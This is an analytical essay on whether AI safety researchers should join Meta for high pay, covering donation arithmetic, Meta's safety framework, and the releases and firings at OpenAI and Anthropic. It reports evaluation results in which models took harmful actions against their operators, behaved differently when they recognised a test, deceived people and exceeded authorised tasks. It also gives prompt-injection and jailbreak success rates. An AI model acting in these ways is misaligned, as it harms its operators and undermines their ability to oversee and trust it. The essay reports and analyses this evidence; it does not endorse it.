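The gain from exchanging one researcher for 22 is smaller than it looks. Other donors might have funded some of the 22 anyway, the donor's own safety work stops, and the donor's work at Meta may bring dangerous AI closer. Let f be the fraction of the 22 whom nobody else would have funded, w the value of the safety work lost, and h the harm done at Meta, with w and h measured in the yearly output of one ordinary safety researcher. The move reduces risk only if 22 × f is greater than w + h.

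For a safety researcher good enough to attract an offer of this size, w could be large. If that person does the work of ten ordinary researchers, and half of the 22 would have found other funding, the gain is 11 researchers' work and the loss is 10, before counting any harm. Someone who trains models at Anthropic gives up little or no safety work by moving, so w may be close to zero, and the result then depends on f and h.

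Nobody has measured h, but we can work out how small it would have to be for the move to do more good than harm. Meta would be paying $25 million a year, enough for 50 safety researchers. If a dollar of capabilities work did as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, h would be 50, and the move would do more harm than good even if nobody else would have funded any of the 22. With f at one half and w at zero, the donor does more good than harm only if a dollar of capabilities work at Meta does less than about 22 per cent as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, which is possible but far from certain.

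The case for moving is even weaker in hindsight. At the offer price, the $10 million stake in the example would have become $59 million or $148 million, depending on which 2025 share price one uses. At $59 million, the surplus from moving shrinks to $41 million and the donations to about $21 million. At $148 million, the researcher would have had more to give by staying. Pollard reported that Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of stock with its own shares, so each donated share would have gone further. However, a recruit whose Meta stock vested quickly could have started donating in 2025, while many of Anthropic's staff cannot give away most of their shares until spring 2027. That difference matters a good deal if the most dangerous systems are only a few years away.

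### How much more money AI safety could use

Donations help only if someone can spend them well, and people who work on AI safety often say that good founders and researchers are scarcer than money. One pseudonymous writer in the field roughly estimated how much it could spend if it suddenly became rich. The largest figure was $7 billion a year, in the most optimistic case, for hiring staff away from AI companies to work on safety. That would pay for 50 exceptional people at $100 million a year each, roughly Meta's price, and 200 more junior people at $10 million each. Computing power for safety research might take another $100 million a year, and public campaigns up to $500 million. Protective masks for every American, as a defence against an AI-designed disease, would be a one-time cost of about $3 billion. Rewards for AI systems that report their own misbehaviour, and computing power for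 AI agents that do safety research, could take almost any amount.

The writer presented these as a minimum and thought there were much better uses for donations at the time. The list is still useful for judging the Meta donor's $11 million a year. That sum pays for 22 people at ordinary salaries, but only one junior person at the pay needed to lure lab staff. If a safety researcher takes Meta's money and the field then has to spend it on hiring an equally good replacement at Meta's rates, the field ends up worse off. The argument for donating holds only while capable people are willing to do safety work for much less than a lab would pay.

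Anthropic's wealth may make a further donation worth less. According to Pollard, its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. If only 1 per cent of the founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, it would supply $112 million a year, ten times what the Meta donor in the example could give. The best-known safety groups would probably get funding first. As funding grows, it becomes more likely that someone else would have funded whatever a new donor chooses, which lowers f.

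But none of that money is certain to reach AI safety. The founders' pledge covers philanthropy in general, and non-profits working on poverty and animal welfare hope for a share. The US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that putting large sums to use is "not an automatic step". The founders' stock could also lose much of its value before they give it away.

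Donations from a researcher paid by Meta, unlike those from Anthropic's founders, would not have depended on Anthropic's success. If Anthropic had failed, which was a real possibility in the summer of 2025, its founders' pledge would have been worth little just when safety groups most needed other donors. Meta's pay was therefore a kind of insurance for the field. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The movement had already lost a major backer when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fraud came to light. Groups that want to criticise Anthropic have a further reason to look for other donors.

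In 2025, a large donation from a Meta recruit could have been valuable, especially to groups that existing donors were overlooking. By the end of 2026, the same donation was probably worth less, though how much less depends on what the founders and their staff choose to fund.

### Whether pay bends judgement

Every calculation so far assumes that the researcher weighs the options honestly. One person applying for AI safety jobs, including one on a safety team at Google DeepMind, worried that a lab's pay might influence their decision. They promised close friends and family that if they took a lab job, they would donate anything it paid above what a less lucrative job would. Almost immediately the lab job became much less attractive, though they had not yet received an offer. They already lived well below their means, and they noticed that the money attracted them only when they compared how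 they felt with and without the pledge.

This is one person's report of their own feelings, and other readings are possible. One reader suggested that the thought of handing over a large sum may be unpleasant in itself, apart from any wish to keep it. Another, who was also looking for work at a lab, reported feeling indifferent to the pay. Still, the applicant's advice is easy to follow. Anyone who says they would join Meta to donate could make the same promise publicly before deciding, and see whether they still want to go. The promise would also answer the objection that people who plan to earn to give often end up keeping the money.

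Someone who stays at Anthropic should be just as suspicious of their own reasons. In August 2026 the company was reportedly asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Amodei had reportedly become concerned that such large sums would make it harder to keep people who were committed to the mission. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had honestly said they would not be happy.

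The question is a weak test of motive. Candidates can guess which answer the company prefers and give it without sacrificing anything, and some were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching to get through the process. The applicant's pledge is a better test because keeping it costs money. But the question is about the decision that Anthropic's stock is most likely to distort. If a safety-motivated employee came to believe that Anthropic should stop building more powerful models, acting on that belief could wipe out most of what they own. A researcher at Meta has less at stake in such a decision, because Meta earns its money from advertising and its shares would keep much of their value if it closed its superintelligence lab.

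## Where a safety researcher has influence

Even if every lab paid the same, a safety-motivated researcher would want to work where their findings could change which models a company trains, when it releases them and what safeguards it adds. In the summer of 2025, Meta's recruits could only guess how much influence they would have, because Meta Superintelligence Labs was weeks old and had released nothing. By December 2026, Meta had published new safety rules and several safety reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made decisions that tested their stated missions.

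### Meta's safety staff

At least two of Meta's safety researchers came from Wang's old company, Scale AI. Summer Yue was its vice-president of research and director of safety and standards before she became a director at MSL, according to IQ.wiki's page on her. Julian Michael headed Scale's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab and writes on his website that he now works on the same subjects at Meta. Having worked for Wang may give them easier access to him but also make them slower to oppose him. Neither seems to have said publicly how much influence they have over Meta's models.

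Felix Binder, who works on MSL's alignment team, tries to shape a model's values and character early in training so that they last through the later stages, according to his profile for a training programme in alignment research, MATS's *Felix Binder*. This resembles the job Carlsmith took at Anthropic, so a researcher who wants to do that kind of work can now do it at Meta too. Other safety jobs there are closer to ordinary product work. Meta's *AI Research Scientist*, an advertisement for the Safety Alignment team, lists fine-tuning models to follow Meta's safety policies as well as research on new methods.

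The fullest insider's account is *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* by Saxe (2026), who helped lead Meta's AI security work until he left in February 2026. He got involved with Llama by reading the team's internal posts and messaging people about adding security work, and his team later did the same for smart glasses and WhatsApp. He wrote that someone with a good enough idea could be working on one of the company's most important AI systems a week later.

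That lends some support to Shlegeris's argument that a few safety staff can achieve something at a careless company. But Saxe also found that how far an idea spread depended partly on its author's prestige, contacts and rank. After he handed a successful project to colleagues, he had so little to show that he feared losing his job. He never sensed a shared purpose across Meta, and thought OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had more of one. He worked on security, mostly before MSL existed, so alignment researchers under Wang may have a different experience.

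### Who can stop a release

In April 2026, Meta replaced its safety framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Meta now acknowledges, at least on paper, the risks that 80,000 Hours had faulted it for ignoring.

Staff first test a model without its safeguards. If releasing it could substantially help cause a catastrophe, Meta rates it "high" risk and may release it only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A "critical" rating also restricts further development. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the rating.

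The director has some power, since a high rating forces the company to act, but the decision procedure doesn't give the director a veto. One passage lets either official approve a release, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. That officer is Wang, who also runs the lab that builds the models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly told Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The person who decides whether a model is safe enough is therefore under heavy pressure to release it.

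Employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But all reports eventually reach the chief AI officer, which makes the channel less useful for complaints about him. Meta's governance staff also receive the reports, and its board oversees risk management.

The new framework also softened an older promise. Meta had previously promised to "stop development" of a model with a critical risk that it could not reduce. It now promises to continue development only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The practical difference may be small, because Meta judges the risk under both versions.

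### What Meta's safety reports reveal

Meta has applied these rules to several models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covers MSL's first model, Muse Spark, and lists Yue as the contact. The safety team could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model "high" risk. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and released it in the Meta AI assistant without giving outside developers access.

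The team also published an embarrassing result. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time in a test that gives an AI agent reasons to act against its operators, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta released the model anyway, arguing that the assistant could not yet act as an agent in that way. When it opened the successor to outside developers in July, the rate had fallen to 1.1 per cent, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

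| Test (per cent) | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions as an agent (lower is better) | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacks that succeeded through instructions hidden in what the agent reads (lower is better) | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Attempts to get round the model's refusals that succeeded (lower is better) | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
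| Honesty under pressure to lie (higher is better) | 89.1 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.4 |

The improvement suggests that safety staff could get serious weaknesses fixed within three months. Meta also had a commercial reason to fix them, since developers do not want an agent that a hidden instruction can hijack. Some of the improvement may also have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark did this more often than any other model it had examined. Meta's own follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. The model's output mentioned a possible test in about 20 per cent of samples from public tests and 2 per cent from Meta's internal ones. Version 1.1 then scored 55 per cent on a test of how well a model understands its own situation, up from 29 per cent.

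These reports are more candid than publicity requires, and were evidently written by people who had access to the models before release. But in both cases the process ended in a release, so the reports don't show what would happen if the safety team wanted to stop one.

Before these changes, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Meta a D in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+. Meta's grade better describes the company when recruits joined in 2025 than when it published the Muse reports.

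### The Virtue AI hires

Meta's hiring of Virtue AI's three founders and their colleagues in June 2026 seemed to signal that it wanted more safety expertise. Axios reported that an internal memo described keeping Meta's products "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as "foundational". Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Nat Friedman, and Sanmi Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. The start-up's tools attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses and blocked dangerous behaviour while the systems ran. Its earlier clients included OpenAI and Anthropic.

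On 2 October, just over three months later, Meta confirmed that it was letting the Virtue AI staff go. According to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". Stone added that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models.

Stone's explanation could be true. Academics who run a small company together may well dislike working in a very large one, and Meta had put the founders under two different managers. But "work styles" could also refer to a dispute over how much testing a product needs or who may delay it. Neither the founders' account of the break nor any recommendation that Meta rejected is public, so the case does not establish that Meta dismissed them for taking safety too seriously. It is also weak evidence about the alignment team, which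 does different work and was publishing reports before the founders arrived.

This case does show how insecure such a job can be. The specialists were well known and hired as a group for an announced purpose, yet they lost their positions before they could have learned much about how Meta makes decisions. A lone researcher with less standing could hardly count on more time. Anyone who moved to Meta for influence would need to ask who could end the role, as well as what it was.

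### How long recruits stayed

Some of the most prominent capabilities recruits did not stay long either. Tulloch left after about 11 months and Jiahui Yu after about 14. Albergotti reported that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant. That makes a sudden quarrel less likely, but his reasons are unclear.

Most of the reasons people left MSL are unknown. According to Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, morale across Meta was poor in 2026 after its leaders planned to cut team sizes by 60 per cent because of AI and Zuckerberg then changed his mind. That may have encouraged some people to leave, but it doesn't explain any particular departure. Pay can also affect when people leave. Saxe counted the days between vesting dates and daydreamed about quitting the morning after his stock vested.

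Wang was still in charge in October 2026. Luke Metz, a well-known OpenAI researcher, joined Meta in August and reports to him, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned earlier in 2026. His second stint at OpenAI lasted less than eight months, so short stays evidently happen at other companies too.

Departures matter more for safety staff than for people hired to build models. When an engineer who has improved a training method leaves, the company keeps the improvement. A safety researcher's influence depends more on trust, because managers have to believe a warning before they will delay a product over it. MSL took nine months to build Muse Spark, so someone who stayed for 11 months would have seen one major model through and had little chance to apply what they learned to the next. When allies leave,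 the researcher also has to win over their replacements.

### Whether the hiring helped Meta catch up

A capabilities recruit's effect on the race between labs depends on whether the team they joined made progress, and Meta's team did. In April 2026 Meta claimed that its rebuilt methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026). *Life After Llama* reports that independent testers measured Meta's Muse Spark at 39.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.7 and GPT-5.4 at 41.6.

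By September Meta was closer to the front. Its Muse Spark 1.3, then available only to selected partners, ranked third behind two Claude models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October Muse Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). Scores fell between those months even as the models improved, so the scale has probably changed and only the rankings are worth comparing. Meta has also pushed down prices. In November its small model Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

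Outsiders cannot separate the recruits' effect on the recovery from the effect of Meta's computers. Zuckerberg recalled that Wang's first advice to him was to rely on a small number of very good people, and the recovery fits that advice. But Witman reported that Meta also expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure.

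Still, the earlier calculation of donations left the harm from capabilities work at Meta unknown, and it is now hard to put that harm close to zero. The recruits helped turn Meta from a company that was well behind into a serious competitor. They probably did less to advance the most capable AI, since Anthropic's best models stayed ahead in these rankings. The main danger is that rivals hurry because Meta is close behind them, and nobody has measured that effect.

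Meta's progress also strengthens the case for doing safety work there. Hassabis's 2025 objection that Meta was not at the frontier is much weaker now. A safety researcher at Meta now works on models close to the best available, at a company whose products reach billions of people.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept to their missions

The clearest recent example of safety staff affecting a release is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release the next month. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A deceptive model is also a worse product,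 and OpenAI released a successor in mid-November, so the sacrifice was limited. But the company gave up a planned launch in a close race because of safety tests, and no comparable decision at Meta is public.

Less than two weeks after that report, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that all three feared the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI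 said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that was too strict for their work. Outsiders cannot tell without the investigation's findings. The uncertainty is itself a problem for someone choosing a job, because staff who don't know what they may tell outside evaluators will probably tell them less, and those evaluators are among the few people who can check a lab's claims.

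In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise that was important to its reputation, to pause development unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. The argument is reasonable, and close to Carlsmith's, but Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise too, and a promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons to continue. A safety researcher at Anthropic who found a serious danger could once have pointed to a rule that required a pause, but would now have to persuade the company's leaders that a pause was worth it. Meta's framework still sets conditions for continuing to develop a model with a critical risk, though Meta has never had to show that it would follow them.

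On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to advance faster, so they can hardly have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. The number of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's claims, but it is not evidence that Meta is safer.

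Since 2025, Meta's safety staff have had some effect on its models, while Anthropic's employees have become rich and their company has withdrawn its best-known promise. Neither half of Mann's contrast between money at Meta and influence at Anthropic fits this record. OpenAI has both held back a model and fired people who worked on safety. A safety researcher who wants to be heard still has better reason to join OpenAI or Anthropic than Meta, mainly because OpenAI has shown that test results can stop a launch and Anthropic has many more employees who would back a warning. This advantage is much smaller for someone who trains models at either company than for someone whose job is to produce such warnings.
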